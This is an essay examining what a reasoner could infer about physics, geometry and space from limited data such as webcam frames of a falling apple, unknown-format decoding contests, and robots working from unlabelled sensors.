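titotal's argument for three-dimensional objects uses two images of an apple that has turned slightly. Bennett and colleagues show that two orthographic views of four or more points can rule out a rigid object. If one rigid object does fit, however, so does an entire family of them, each turning about an axis with a different slant. Belhumeur and colleagues give an example with simulated heads. A normal head turned by 5 degrees looks nearly the same as a flattened one turned by 7 degrees or an elongated one turned by 3.5. So the two images might show that the apple has depth, but not how much. With perspective, two views can determine the shape in principle,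 although the estimate is very sensitive to noise if the movement is small.

Bennett and colleagues report that viewers shown two frames of moving dots perceive a single rigid shape, even though a whole family of rigid shapes would fit both frames. They suggest that human vision uses constraints besides rigidity. Someone who feels certain of an apple's shape after seeing two photographs may be relying on those constraints too.

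### Three frames of a fall

Webcams commonly record 30 frames a second. If an apple is released at the first of three successive frames, it has fallen 5.45 millimetres by the second and 21.8 millimetres by the third. It therefore falls 16.35 millimetres in the second interval, 10.9 millimetres more than in the first. That difference equals the acceleration of gravity multiplied by the square of the time between frames, a thirtieth of a second.

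Three frames can refute constant speed, but they can't test constant acceleration, because any three positions fit some constant acceleration, just as any two points fit some straight line. The three positions here also fit a rule by which each step is three times as long as the one before. Distinguishing the two rules requires a fourth frame, for which constant acceleration predicts a position of 49.05 millimetres and the tripling rule predicts 70.85.

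The machine measures positions in pixels, not millimetres. With the same webcam one metre away, the 10.9 millimetres correspond to about 6.5 pixels. If each position is uncertain by half a pixel, the acceleration is uncertain by about 19%. Better tracking would reduce that error but would not reveal the physical scale. An apple twice as wide and twice as far away, falling with twice the acceleration, would give the same images. The machine also cannot determine the time between frames.

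### From acceleration to gravity

Even if the machine has enough frames to be confident of constant acceleration, Newton's law of gravity is a much larger claim, that all masses attract one another with a force proportional to each mass and to the inverse square of the distance. titotal's main argument is that a webcam cannot detect such a force between the things it sees.

Newton's law gives a force of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons between two 0.1-kilogram apples half a metre apart, which accelerates each apple at 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared. (titotal's figure for the acceleration is about ten times too low, but this doesn't affect the argument.) With no other forces, each apple would move 1.3 nanometres in ten seconds, less than a millionth of the roughly 1.7 millimetres that one pixel covers at a distance of one metre. titotal estimates that a gentle breeze exerts a force of 0.02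 newtons on an apple, more than seven billion times the gravitational force. Averaging over many videos might not help, because two apples side by side could alter the airflow so that it pushes them together. When Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between masses in the eighteenth century, he needed balls of about 160 kilograms, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

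Without that background, two apples falling side by side are evidence against universal attraction. They accelerate in the same direction and not visibly towards each other, so the simplest conclusion is that they exert no force on each other. titotal lists several other explanations for the fall. The camera might be in an accelerating spaceship, the ground might pull on everything with a constant force, an unseen property like electric charge might cause the motion, or objects might simply accelerate unless something stops them.

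The images also cannot establish that gravity follows an inverse-square law. titotal asks why the machine should prefer an inverse square to an inverse cube or a logarithm. A commenter replied that an inverse-square law is natural in three dimensions. titotal agreed that it would be worth considering, but asked what evidence there was that the force varied with distance at all. The apple's fall provides almost none, because falling 22 millimetres brings the apple closer to the centre of the Earth by about one part in 300 million, which increases its acceleration by about seven parts in a billion.

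The evidence that separated Einstein's theory from Newton's came from astronomy. Mercury's orbit shifts by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts (titotal gives 38), and light that passes close to the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds. For an apple at the Earth's surface, Einstein's corrections are around one part in a billion, so over a fall of 22 millimetres the two theories differ by less than the width of an atom.

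Longer film of the same kind would not change this. titotal points out that the twenty-first frame of a fall adds very little to the first twenty, and compares this to how a 400-megapixel camera records hardly more than a toy one in a dark room with the lens cap on. Different footage would be more useful, especially if the machine could move the camera or choose what to drop.

### The best replies

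The accelerating spaceship is an awkward example for titotal because it was part of Einstein's reasoning. Einstein started from the idea that someone in a closed room can't distinguish gravity from the room's acceleration. A machine that considered the spaceship explanation would therefore have one of the ingredients of general relativity. But it would need to have seen different bodies fall at the same rate, which one apple cannot show. Einstein also had special relativity, which came from what physicists knew about light.

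Some of titotal's critics looked for that knowledge in the optical detail of a real photograph. One commenter accepted that titotal's pictures, which were computer graphics, probably contained no spectral lines or diffraction patterns, but thought a real photograph might. Another replied that even a good camera would not record such effects unless someone arranged the scene to show them. A third proposed deriving Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism from the light on the apple, and then relativity from those equations.

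The light carries some information. Drops of water on the apple bend it, and a sharp image might reveal the rule it follows, but Newton could explain the same bending with a theory of light particles. Relativity depends on the speed of light, and light travels about 3,000 kilometres in an exposure of a hundredth of a second, so everything in the room would look the same if light arrived instantly.

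The bent blade of grass, which Yudkowsky thought might be enough in a single frame, has a similar problem. titotal notes that the machine doesn't know the blade's mass, density or internal structure. In the standard model of a thin elastic strip, the curve depends on the ratio of the blade's weight to its stiffness, so doubling both would produce the same picture. The blade is evidence of a downward force, but not of the force's strength or source.

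Another commenter on *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* argued that apples and grass could not exist in a purely Newtonian world, because they depend on chemistry and so on quantum physics. If a machine could work out which laws allow apples, the existence of one would be strong evidence about physics. titotal answered that the pictures showed an apple and grass that needed neither theory of gravity. The commenter replied that such graphics are more complicated than the laws of physics, which is a fair point about simplicity. But the argument works only if the machine can recognize the apple as an organism, and the frames show it only as a red patch. The machine would also have to simulate chemistry under many possible laws to see which produce apples, which is far more work than fitting a curve to a fall.

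Another commenter in the same thread questioned whether Newton's theory deserves to be the default. Newton's and Einstein's theories predict nearly the same force, so observing that force favours neither, and Einstein's equation is short for anyone who already has the geometry of curved spaces. titotal replied that a programmer simulating an apple in a room would use neither theory and would just make things accelerate downwards. The commenter objected that this confuses the length of a law with the length of the code needed to calculate its effects. The distinction is valid, but constant downward acceleration is also the shortest of the three laws, and it accounts for everything in the film.

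None of this refutes the weaker claim that the machine would merely consider relativity. The frames even support it slightly, because they rule out theories in which a released apple hangs still or moves at constant speed, and so raise the probability of every theory in which it accelerates. But the probabilities of Newton's theory of gravity, Einstein's, the spaceship explanation and a bare rule of downward acceleration all rise by the same factor, so their ranking still comes from the prior.

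### Finding the separate quantities

These arguments start with quantities that somebody has already chosen, such as depth, height and acceleration. A machine that receives only images would have to find them itself. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) studied programs that try to do this. The researchers assumed that a few independent factors, such as an object's size and position, produce each image, and asked whether a program can recover a description in which each number corresponds to one factor.

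Locatello and colleagues prove that finding the independent factors behind a set of images from the images alone is impossible in general, even with unlimited data. Suppose two independent factors, a and b, both follow the same bell curve centred on zero. Then (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 are also independent and follow the same bell curve. The same collection of images could therefore come from a world where a and b are the true factors or from one where the two mixtures are. A program that found the right factors for one world would have the wrong ones for the other. They prove that infinitely many such mixtures exist for any set of two or more independent continuous factors, not only those that follow bell curves.

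They also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of images. Random starting values and settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. Some models did separate the factors well, but the researchers found no reliable way to identify those models without labels that gave the true factors. A similar problem arises in faul_sname's argument, where someone who already knows the answer has to judge whether a decoded picture looks right.

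The theorem is compatible with Ullman's because it covers unordered images and allows any process to turn factors into pixels, whereas Ullman assumes a particular kind of camera and several views of a rigid object. Locatello and colleagues say that real data may have structure that a learner with suitable biases could use. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that some models may naturally learn the true factors instead of a mixture of them. That would be a fortunate match between the model's bias and the world, and the images alone could not confirm it.

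The factors are provably identifiable under suitable assumptions. If the data are weighted sums of independent sources that do not follow bell curves, a method from the 1990s called independent component analysis recovers the sources, up to their order and scale. With more complicated mixing, the sources generally cannot be identified without further information. Later proofs rely on information such as the time at which each image was taken, or pairs of images between which only a few factors have changed. The frames of a film of a falling apple are ordered in time, but a learner still needs an assumption about which things stay the same from one frame to the next.

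## Decoding contests with files of unknown format

Several people have set contests in which strangers try to make sense of a file without being told its format. The contests are informal experiments on how much a reasoner can infer from the structure of data. They are imperfect because the solvers already know a lot about pictures, computers and physics, and usually share a culture with whoever made the file.

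### Messages meant for strangers

In April 2016 the astronomer René Heller posted 1,902,341 binary digits on social media as a pretend radio message from a star 50 light years away. The number of digits is the product of the primes 7, 359 and 757. Arranged in rows of 359 digits, the message forms seven black-and-white pages of 757 rows each. The first page is a frame that marks the size of a page, the second counts from 0 to 756 in binary, and the third lists the first 757 prime numbers. The other four are pictures of a wave, an alien, a radio telescope and some planets. Each picture has two huge numbers above it, one for a length and one for a time.

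An interim count gave 47 successful teams. *Decryption of Messages from Extraterrestrial Intelligence Using the Power of Social Media* (Heller, 2017) reports a final count of 66 correct submissions, only about half of them fully independent because a spoiler had appeared online. In *René Heller's SETI Decrypt Challenge*, a solver called collinsmark, who needed a few hours, advised others to display the digits in a browser and keep resizing the window, a method that works very well but relies on human vision.

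Heller also gave contestants a lot of help. One hint revealed that the message was an image, and one of the six contest questions was how tall the aliens typically were. Anyone who read that question knew to look for an alien and a number for its height. Heller concedes that nobody has shown people would read the numbers this way without the questions.

The unit of length came partly from outside the file. The number above the alien is 6.048 × 10³⁴, in units of a slightly altered Planck length, a distance calculated from physical constants. With the ordinary Planck length, the alien would be 98 centimetres tall, not the intended 2.45 metres. Solvers got the right height because the number above the wave was the radio signal's wavelength in the same units, and they could calculate that wavelength, 66.3 centimetres, from the frequency in Heller's announcement. The two numbers alone give only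 the ratio of the alien's height to the wavelength, which is 3.7.

*Testing SETI Message Designs* (Busch and Reddick, 2009) describes an earlier test that used a message without pictures. Michael Busch wrote about 75,000 bits in an invented symbolic language, and Rachel Reddick decoded them in about twelve hours. She noticed two strings that occurred almost equally often and always in the same order, and correctly guessed that they were brackets. She worked out other symbols from how they were used. One always stood between identical numbers, so it meant "equals", and another always stood between different numbers. This part of the decoding needed hardly any knowledge of our world.

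Reddick found the step from mathematics to physics the hardest. The message introduced physics through pure numbers such as 1,836, the ratio of the proton's mass to the electron's, which only someone who already knows the results of physical measurements would recognise. She also recognised the chemical formula for water and already knew what the Sun is made of. When Busch gave her an older message made of pictures, she found it trivial to decode because she only had to adjust the width of her text editor's window.

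A third message came from A Sign in Space, an art project by Daniela de Paulis. A European spacecraft orbiting Mars sent it to Earth as a coded signal in May 2023. According to ESA's *To Mars and back*, an online community of 5,000 people took ten days to extract an image of scattered white dots on black. A year after that, Ken and Keli Chaffin, a father and daughter, found that the dots were the starting state of a cellular automaton. After 6,625 steps, the dots briefly form diagrams of five amino acids. The SETI Institute quotes Ken Chaffin as calling the notation "universal (hopefully)".

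The automaton's rule is reversible, so every step contains the same information as the first. The Chaffins could tell that step 6,625 was special because it showed the kind of diagrams chemists draw. A program might have picked out the same step as unusually orderly, but it would not have identified the shapes as molecules. The designers confirmed the answer, and the participants then failed to agree on what the amino acids meant, as the news outlet KVIA reported.

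### Finding a short program

In the summer of 2022, a LessWrong user set a contest based on Yudkowsky's story. Contestants received a file of 16,760 bytes and had to describe exactly how a program had generated it. Forum readers solved it in two days, although the organiser had allowed two weeks.

The program starts with the list 1.3, 2.1, −0.5 and works along it, adding numbers to the end. At each step it looks at the next two numbers, x and y. If either is more than 2 away from zero, it adds x/2 and moves on by one place. Otherwise it adds xy + 1, x − y and y − x, and moves on by two. Since 2.1 is greater than 2, the first two steps add 0.65 and 1.05. In the third, x is −0.5 and y is 0.65, so the program adds 0.675, −1.15 and 1.15. The file contains the first 2,095 numbers.

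Solvers soon saw that every eighth byte was nearly always one of four values, which suggested groups of eight. One tried reading each group as a double-precision floating-point number, the standard way computers store decimals. The results all lay between −4 and 4.2 and began with round values such as 1.3 and 2.1. Others noticed that many numbers were followed by their negatives or were half of an earlier number. The winner, who wrote a short program that reproduced the file exactly, said the floating-point reading had saved a lot of time.

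That reading relies on prior knowledge, since engineers on Earth designed the format. The organiser regretted using the format. But another solver found some of the structure without that knowledge, by treating each group as 64 plain bits and counting how many bits differed between pairs of groups. Halving a number in this format usually changes only a few bits, so related numbers stood out even when they were far apart in the file. A reasoner who had never seen the format might have worked out the program that way, though probably not in two days.

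Aside from the format, the contest was also easy because the file was a complete record of the program's work. Every number after the first three was therefore a simple function of one or two earlier ones, and solvers could confirm one relation before looking for the next. By contrast, a webcam records very little of what happens in the world it films.

The organiser then posted a much harder sequel, *Challenge: A Much More Alien Message*. Its generator was about as long as the first one and used only whole-number arithmetic, logic and lists, but took nearly ten minutes to run. The organiser expected to be "shocked if anyone solved this one", and nobody had posted a solution in the thread by May 2024. One laptop could test about 53,000 such programs a year if it ran each one to completion. A simplicity prior doesn't account for running time, so it could rank this program very high even if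 nobody had a practical way to find it. The lack of a solution is only weak evidence of difficulty because, as one commenter suggested, many people may have lost interest after the first contest.

### A photograph of bismuth

The contest closest to the webcam argument came out of the ray-tracer debate. One of faul_sname's critics had argued that sensor data can depend so heavily on the hardware that nobody could decode the data without knowing the hardware, and that decoding a camera's raw format "might as well be impossible". In 2022 this critic set a contest called Eavesdropping on Aliens, with a file of more than a megabyte that supposedly came from an alien sensor.

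faul_sname had made two predictions. One was that a decoder and its compressed data would together take up less space than the file did after ordinary compression with gzip. The other was that the winning programs would generate a model, render it much as the original process had, and add a table of corrections, and so would look less like general-purpose compressors.

The setter had started with a photograph of bismuth, a metal that forms rainbow-coloured crystals, and disguised it in several steps:

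1. Keep only one colour value for each pixel, in the pattern of a Bayer filter, the grid of tiny red, green and blue filters on many camera sensors.
2. Stretch each value from 8 bits to 24 and add random noise.
3. Cut each 24-bit value into four groups of six bits, and add a seventh bit to each group as a parity bit, which makes the number of 1s even so that a receiver can detect errors.
4. Put a 78-bit prelude and a header of 87 groups in front, the first 37 of them with an odd number of 1s.

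The main solver undid these steps out of order. A picture appeared as soon as the solver read the file in groups of seven bits and skipped most of them, even though the solver had cut the groups in the wrong place and mistaken the parity bit for a plus or minus sign. Statistics on neighbouring groups later showed that this bit belonged to the previous group and always made the number of 1s even. The solver also worked out that each 24-bit value was an 8-bit value multiplied by 65,793, which repeats the eight bits three times, plus random noise from 0 to 1,676.

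The setter had expected people to work out the parity bits before they could see anything, and conceded that little difficulty remained once someone could recognise the picture. The solver could tell from the picture that a partly wrong layout was nearly right. It also suggested that the file came from something like a camera, which made a colour filter worth looking for. A reverse image search led to the original stock photograph. The solver did decode a colour-filter pattern from the data alone, which counts against the critic's pessimism about raw formats, but someone who had never heard of such filters would have found it much harder.

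The choice of file also made success more likely. The setter first built a stream of imitation telemetry (readings from many instruments packed together), but replaced it with a picture because any file of that size that wasn't an image seemed impossible to decode.

The results on compression were less favourable to faul_sname. The solver first estimated that the file could be compressed to 741,809 bytes at best, not counting the decoder. The noise took up 465,255 of these, because 347,475 pixels each needed about 10.7 bits to specify a random number. The other 276,554 held the photograph, compressed with the general-purpose program zpaq. Later, a general-purpose compressor reached 713,248 bytes on rearranged data. A compressor written for this file reached 712,439 bytes, not counting headers, which was about 0.1% smaller.

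faul_sname's first prediction held, since even the estimate of 741,809 bytes left around 400,000 for the decoder. The second did not. The best programs contained the layout of the file but nothing about the shape of the crystal. The noise can't explain this, because it takes the same number of bytes whichever way one describes the picture underneath. The solver thought that a 3D model might compete if there were dozens or hundreds of photographs of the same crystal from different angles, but would not pay for itself with one. This agrees with the comparison of two-part codes, in which the renderer lost on a single picture. But nobody built a 3D model of the crystal to check, so the contest shows what capable people found worth trying and not what the shortest possible program looks like.

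### Finding a message's dimensions without looking

A program can find a picture's width without recognising the picture. In *An Optimal, Universal and Agnostic Decoding Method for Message Reconstruction*, Zenil, Adams and colleagues (2023) try every width and measure the complexity of each resulting arrangement of cells. They cut each arrangement into four-by-four patches and look up each patch in a table of outputs from very small programs. A patch that many small programs produce counts as simple. At the right width, related cells line up and the total complexity drops sharply.

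Their first example is the message that the Arecibo radio telescope sent into space in 1974, a picture 23 cells wide and 73 high. The complexity drops at a width of 23. In a set of six images, the deepest drop gave the right width for four, and the right width was among the top three candidates for all six. For about 80% of 102 photographs, complexity was lowest at the right dimensions. Zenil, Abrahão and Ozelim (2024), in *Non-Random Data Encodes Its Geometric and Topological Dimensions*, also applied the method to a three-dimensional scan of a knee and found spikes at 64, the length of a side, and at its multiples. The first candidate gave a mirror image of the knee, and the second gave the correct image.

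Some of these tests were easier than decoding a real message would be. Before the test on the 102 photographs, Zenil and colleagues enlarged each image sixfold in both directions, turning every cell into a square of 36 identical cells. A receiver could not do that to an incoming string of digits without already knowing the picture's width. Enlargement also affected how much noise the Arecibo message could tolerate. At the original size, the drop at 23 was still visible when about 1.5% of the digits were wrong, but it disappeared as errors increased. An enlarged version tolerated far more errors.

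When the researchers say the method needs no prior knowledge, they mean knowledge of how the sender encoded the message. They still assume that the message is compressible and that the sender is not trying to deceive anyone. Using small patches also assumes that neighbouring cells are related. None of these assumptions is specific to our world, so the method is good evidence that inductive bias can be enough to recover a layout.

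However, the method finds the dimensions of the data, not of the world they depict. The knee scan gives three because the scanner recorded a solid block. A photograph of the same knee would give two, as would a photograph taken with a flat sensor in a four-dimensional world. Zenil and colleagues also accept that the little figures in the Arecibo message would be "essentially impossible to recognise" without human context. Hutson (2023), in *Here's how we could begin decoding an alien message using math*, makes the same point by asking whether a shape is an alien body, a spacecraft, an equation or a smudge.

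### Structure without meaning

The critic who set the bismuth contest, faul_sname, also objected more generally that the bytes in a file don't determine how they should be read. Telemetry illustrates this better than pictures do. In the forum debate, faul_sname described a file of 1,209,600 bytes that recorded the pressure at the Hubble Space Telescope once a second for two weeks, then pointed out that a file of that length could instead hold 604,800 readings from each of two sensors, 302,400 four-byte readings from one sensor, or 241,920 readings that each come with a four-byte time. Even with the right layout, the numbers could be in kilopascals, pounds per square inch or atmospheres, or they could be raw counts from a converter, which can't be converted to pressures without its reference voltage and the sensor's data sheet.

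The doubts about layout are the weaker part of this objection, because the example file was all zeros and real readings would settle most of those doubts. A time field, for instance, would be recognizable because its values would increase steadily. The doubts about units and quantities are much harder to remove. Replacing every reading p with 2p + 5 would preserve every pattern in the file, and a temperature that rose and fell in the same way would produce the same file.

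The mathematician Max Newman raised a similar problem in reply to Bertrand Russell, who had argued that physics tells us only about the structure of the external world. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, answered with the theorem that any collection of things has relations with any structure you like, provided there are enough things. Suppose someone claims that the world contains four things and some relation that arranges them in a chain. A spoon, a comet, a sneeze and the number seven satisfy this, because the pairs spoon–comet, comet–sneeze and sneeze–seven make up such a relation, and any other four things can be paired the same way. If we can know only the world's structure, then, as *Is Structure Not Enough* explains, all we can discover about the world is how many things it contains. Russell answered in a letter that scholars still dispute. Landini (2018),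 in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, argues that its printed text is missing a crucial "not".

Someone decoding a file is better off than Russell, because the digits have an order and comparable values. Newman's objection applies once the solver claims that something outside the file shares its structure. Newman considered the defence that only important relations count, and thought it hard to sustain. But a learner that prefers short descriptions can give "important" a fairly definite meaning. A rule such as "each thing is next to the one after it" takes few bits, while a list of a million arbitrary pairs takes many. This preference resolves the spoon and comet example but not the telemetry example, because pressure and temperature can follow equally short rules.

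Another reply, in *What Naturalness Measures* (2026), ties structure to measurement. An observer's instruments determine which quantities the observer can tell apart and how precisely, so nobody chooses the structure freely. This helps someone who knows the instrument, but the solver of an unknown file does not know it. *Relational Observables, Quiddities, and Structural Realism* (2025) holds that a theory about modal structure, meaning what can and must happen, avoids the standard form of the objection. A bare list of pairs does not specify what would have happened if the pressure had been higher.

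In the forum debate, faul_sname asked whether someone who understood the structure of a file but not its meaning could work out the meaning from more data. The critic thought this was not possible in general, because a passive observer can always invent more hypotheses than the data rule out. More data can still help a reader who knows some physics. Busch's message gave each planet a distance and a time, and the squares of the times were proportional to the cubes of the distances, as they are for real planets. Reddick could therefore tell that the numbers described orbits. A physicist from a world of inverse-cube gravity, where the time for a circular orbit is proportional to the square of the distance, would not have recognised the pattern.

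The critic accepted that people can design data that can be understood without outside explanation, as Heller and Busch had. Both started with counting or arithmetic, which a receiver can check within the message, before moving on to physics. But webcam footage of a falling apple is not designed to be understood in this way.

The critic preferred interaction, which is how programmers decipher an unknown format in practice. They type a known date into the software that writes the file, save it and see which bytes change. They also alter a byte, reload the file and read the error message. If the error is that a time cannot be negative, that byte probably belongs to a time. Reading the message relies on human knowledge, since it is in English, but comparing two saved files requires none. Interaction also has limits. For some formats, people know that a certain byte has to be 203 or the file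 won't load, but nobody outside the company that wrote the software knows why.

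## Inferring space from unlabelled sensors and movements

An agent with a body can study its own sensations by changing something and seeing what happens, as a programmer might study an unknown file format. Around 1900 the French mathematician Henri Poincaré argued that people acquire the idea of space this way, and robotics researchers have since turned his argument into algorithms. In simulations, some of these algorithms have inferred how many independent ways a body can move through space from unlabelled streams of numbers.

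### Changes that movement can undo

In *Science and Hypothesis*, Poincaré distinguishes changes in sensation that an observer can undo by moving from those it cannot. If a red ball rolls a metre away, its image on the retina shrinks, but the observer can restore the image by walking a metre after it. If the ball turns blue, walking cannot bring back the red. Poincaré calls the first a change of position and the second a change of state. A being that knew no geometry could not predict which changes it would be able to undo, but it could find out by trying. Movement most regularly undoes changes involving solid bodies, and Poincaré concludes that without such bodies there would be no geometry.

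Movement also gives meaning to distance. In an article for *The Monist*, Poincaré imagines someone with a retina that cannot move, on which images form at four points, A, B, C and D. We would say that A is as far from B as C is from D because a slight movement of the eye takes the image at A to C and the image at B to D. The person with the fixed retina has no reason to say so. A fixed webcam is in much the same position, although objects moving across its view could partly substitute for eye movements if the machine assumes that the objects keep their shape.

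Immanuel Kant argued in 1781 that nobody could get the idea of space from experience, because to experience things as outside oneself and beside one another is already to place them in space. Poincaré held that beings with minds and senses like ours, but educated in a different world, might construct a non-Euclidean geometry or a space of four dimensions. They would then have learned the number of dimensions. Poincaré's learner still starts with an inductive bias, the general concept of a group, which here means a collection of changes that one can combine and reverse. Experience then guides its choice of a particular group.

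For solid bodies in our world, the group has six dimensions, because a body can slide in three directions and turn about three axes. In *L'espace et ses trois dimensions*, a 1903 essay that became part of *The Value of Science*, Poincaré calls the attempt to derive three dimensions from visual sensations alone incomplete and artificial, and turns to movement instead.

### Putting shuffled sensors in order

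Suppose someone shuffles the wires of a camera once, at random. Each entry in the camera's list of output values still always comes from the same pixel, but its place in the list no longer indicates where that pixel lies. A machine that receives these values can recover the layout if neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values.

For example, four light sensors sit in a row, and their wires are arbitrarily labelled P, Q, R and S. Over many scenes, the correlation is 0.9 between P and R, P and S, and Q and S. It is 0.8 between P and Q and between R and S, and 0.7 between Q and R. If correlation falls with distance, Q and R must be at the ends, and the only orders that fit are Q, S, P, R and its reverse. If instead four pairs that form a loop had a correlation of 0.9 and the other two pairs had 0.86, no row would fit, but a square would. Correlations can also show that a layout is two-dimensional.

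Le Roux, Bengio and colleagues (2007), in *Learning the 2-D Topology of Images*, asked whether the two-dimensional layout of images is a very strong prior or something a program can learn from a few examples. They measured how similar the values of different pixels were, then looked for a low-dimensional arrangement that kept similar pixels together. About a thousand images were enough to recover the approximate positions of about a thousand shuffled pixels. When a designer tells a convolutional network which pixels are neighbours, that information could therefore have been learned from the network's images.

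Three frames of a falling apple provide far less data than a thousand images. In three frames, all the pixels that show only a blank wall have nearly the same values, so comparing those values does not reveal the pixels' order. Like the search for a message's width, the method also recovers only the layout of the data, not the layout of the world.

Robots can also use information from their own movements. Pierce and Kuipers (1997), in *Map Learning with Uninterpreted Sensors and Effectors*, connected a learning program to a simulated robot without telling it what the sensors and motors did. The program studied how its motor signals affected its readings, used the results to define a better set of control signals, and built up to a map in stages. It relied on motor signals having smooth effects almost everywhere. Kuipers, Beeson and colleagues, in *Learning from Uninterpreted Experience in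 the SSH*, later described this as "a very restricted version" of the problem. The robot's main sensors were a ring of sonar-like range finders, whose distance readings are already close to a floor plan. In *Map-Learning Critter* (1985), Kuipers had given a predecessor of the program actions with no stated meaning, but also "certain preconceptions" about the abstract properties of its surroundings.

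### Counting the dimensions

Philipona, O'Regan and Nadal (2003), in *Is there something out there?*, turned Poincaré's argument into a calculation. The Neurorobotics Project's *Inferring Space from Sensorimotor Dependencies*, which documents a later implementation, lays out the steps:

1. Keep the body still while the environment changes, and discard every reading that stays constant. Those readings concern only the body's own posture.
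2. Keep the environment still, make many small random movements, and count the independent ways in which the remaining readings change. Call this number p.
3. Keep the body still, let the environment change, and count again. Call this number e.
4. Let both change and count once more. Call this number b.
5. Calculate d = p + e − b.

A change that either the body or the environment could produce adds one to p and one to e, but only one to b. The difference, d, is therefore the number of independent changes that movement can undo.

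Suppose an agent can slide along a rail and hum. The only other thing in its world is a lamp, which can slide along the same rail and change colour. By itself, the agent can produce two kinds of sensory change, in the lamp's apparent size and in the sound of the hum. The lamp by itself can also produce two, in apparent size and in colour. Together they can produce three, so d = 2 + 2 − 3 = 1. This matches the rail's one dimension, because the change they share comes from the distance between them.

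A solid body in a space of n dimensions can slide in n directions and turn in n(n − 1)/2 planes. That makes one independent movement on a line, three on a flat surface, six in our three-dimensional space and ten in a four-dimensional one. An agent that follows the five steps should therefore get different answers in worlds with different numbers of dimensions.

Philipona, O'Regan and colleagues, in *Perception of the structure of the physical world using unknown multimodal sensors*, tried a more robust version on a simulated rat's head. It had 80 light-sensitive cells, two ears and eight whiskers, 90 sensors in all. The simulation randomly mixed the 90 signals into 300 numbers before the program received them, and randomly mixed the program's 300 motor outputs into the head's 16 controls. Six controls set the head's position and orientation, and each eye had three for its direction and two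 for its diaphragm and eyelids. The environment consisted of nine lights, each free to move in three dimensions.

With the lights still, the program counted 14 independent sensory changes rather than 16, because an eye's diaphragm and eyelids have the same effect of letting in more or less light. With the head still and the lights moving, it counted 27, or three for each light. The two sets together contained 35, so the calculation gives 14 + 27 − 35 = 6, the correct number of independent movements for a solid body in three dimensions. The program also found motor commands that produced these six changes. Those commands moved the head as a rigid whole, whereas random commands also moved the eyes and eyelids.

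This result is striking because the number three appears nowhere in the method. But the program's output was six, and the experimenters themselves inferred a three-dimensional space from it. A six-dimensional world in which things slide but never turn would also give six. An agent could tell these worlds apart by trying its movements in different orders. Stepping forward and then turning left leaves a body in a different place from turning left and then stepping forward, while in a world without turning the order would never matter. Philipona and colleagues reported that they were starting to extract this kind of information, which would let the program separate sliding from turning.

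The count can also include changes that have nothing to do with space. The Neurorobotics Project notes that an agent can compensate for a lamp that doubles in brightness by half-closing a diaphragm. If the rat's nine lights could also brighten and dim together, the environment's count would rise to 28. The combined count would stay at 35, because opening or closing both eyes already produces the same change. The result would be 14 + 28 − 35 = 7, which does not match the movements of a solid body in any number of dimensions. Someone who knew what the sensors were could discard the brightness change, but the program has no basis for doing so.

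*A Non-linear Approach to Space Dimension Perception by a Naive Agent* (Laflaquière, Argentieri and colleagues, 2018; first presented in 2012) used a simpler head that could turn but not slide. The head and each of its two eyes turned about three axes, giving nine degrees of freedom, and three lights moved over the surface of a sphere, giving six. The correct combined count was 12, so the result should be 9 + 6 − 12 = 3. These three are the head's rotations, but a flat world where bodies can slide and turn would also give three.

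They mainly studied a practical weakness of the method. Counting independent changes in the ordinary way assumes that doubling a movement doubles its effect on every sensor, which is true only of very small movements. The ordinary count worked well for movements of up to a millionth of a degree and got progressively worse beyond that. A method designed for curved data never got the count for the head or the combined count right on its own, because some movements affected the sensors far more than others did. When the program first adjusted its movements to even out their effects, this second method worked well for movements of up to about a tenth of a degree. A real robot can make movements that small, though they are much smaller than those of an animal looking around. The most accurate version still needed tiny movements for the adjustment.

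### From a number to something usable

A number of dimensions does not help an agent to get anywhere. Terekhov and O'Regan (2016), in *Space as an Invention of Active Agents*, describe an agent that builds something it can use. In their simplest example, a muscle slides a single light sensor back and forth inside the agent's body. The agent receives a reading from the muscle but does not know that it has anything to do with position. It slides the sensor through its whole range and records the light at each muscle reading, then does so again after the scene has shifted. With invented numbers, the two records might be:

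| Muscle reading | 10 | 13 | 20 | 34 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light before the shift | 7 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 6 |
| Light after the shift | 2 | 9 | 4 | 6 | 1 |

The agent pairs the muscle readings at which the light was the same before and after the shift. A light of 2 moved from reading 13 to reading 10, a light of 9 from 20 to 13, a light of 4 from 34 to 20, and a light of 6 from 50 to 34. If a different scene shifts by the same amount, the light values will be different but the four pairs will be the same, so the list of pairs describes the shift rather than the scene. Terekhov and O'Regan call such a list a "sensible rigid displacement", meaning a movement as it appears to the agent's senses.

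They then simulated a retina with nine light sensors that could slide in two directions, and the agent built 8,281 of these lists. After seeing a circle make a displacement, the agent could recognise the same displacement made by a square, a triangle or a star. It could also distinguish a scene that had moved from one that had stretched, and tell that two routes led to the same place. In a pilot test, scenes that stretched as well as shifted gave lists with fewer than 3% as many pairs as scenes that only shifted, so a simple rule could discard those lists. Because the retina could not turn, the agent treated position as spatial but not orientation. In *Learning agent's spatial configuration* (2018), an agent with an arm that could also turn its retina learned a structure that included both. It had the shape of a plane, for the retina's position, combined with a circle, for its direction.

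A program can develop a similar structure by learning to predict, without being told to look for matches. Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz (2019), in *Unsupervised Emergence of Egocentric Spatial Structure from Sensorimotor Prediction*, trained a neural network only to predict what an agent would sense after its next movement. The network converted each motor position into a short code, usually of three numbers, and used the codes to make its prediction. In the more realistic of their two simulations, a three-segment arm moved a 16-by-16-pixel camera around a horizontal plane in a room full of random objects.

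What the network learned depended on when the surroundings moved. In a simple grid world, prediction was impossible and the codes were more or less arbitrary when the surroundings moved during the agent's own movements. When the surroundings never moved, motor positions that put the sensor in nearly the same place received nearly the same code. When the surroundings moved only between the agent's movements, equal movements of the sensor also became equal steps in the code. This happened because the agent had received the same views from different arm positions, which made it useful to treat equal movements alike. Results for the arm in the room were similar, except that the codes picked up some of the layout even when the room moved during the agent's movements, because the walls limited what the camera could see from each position.

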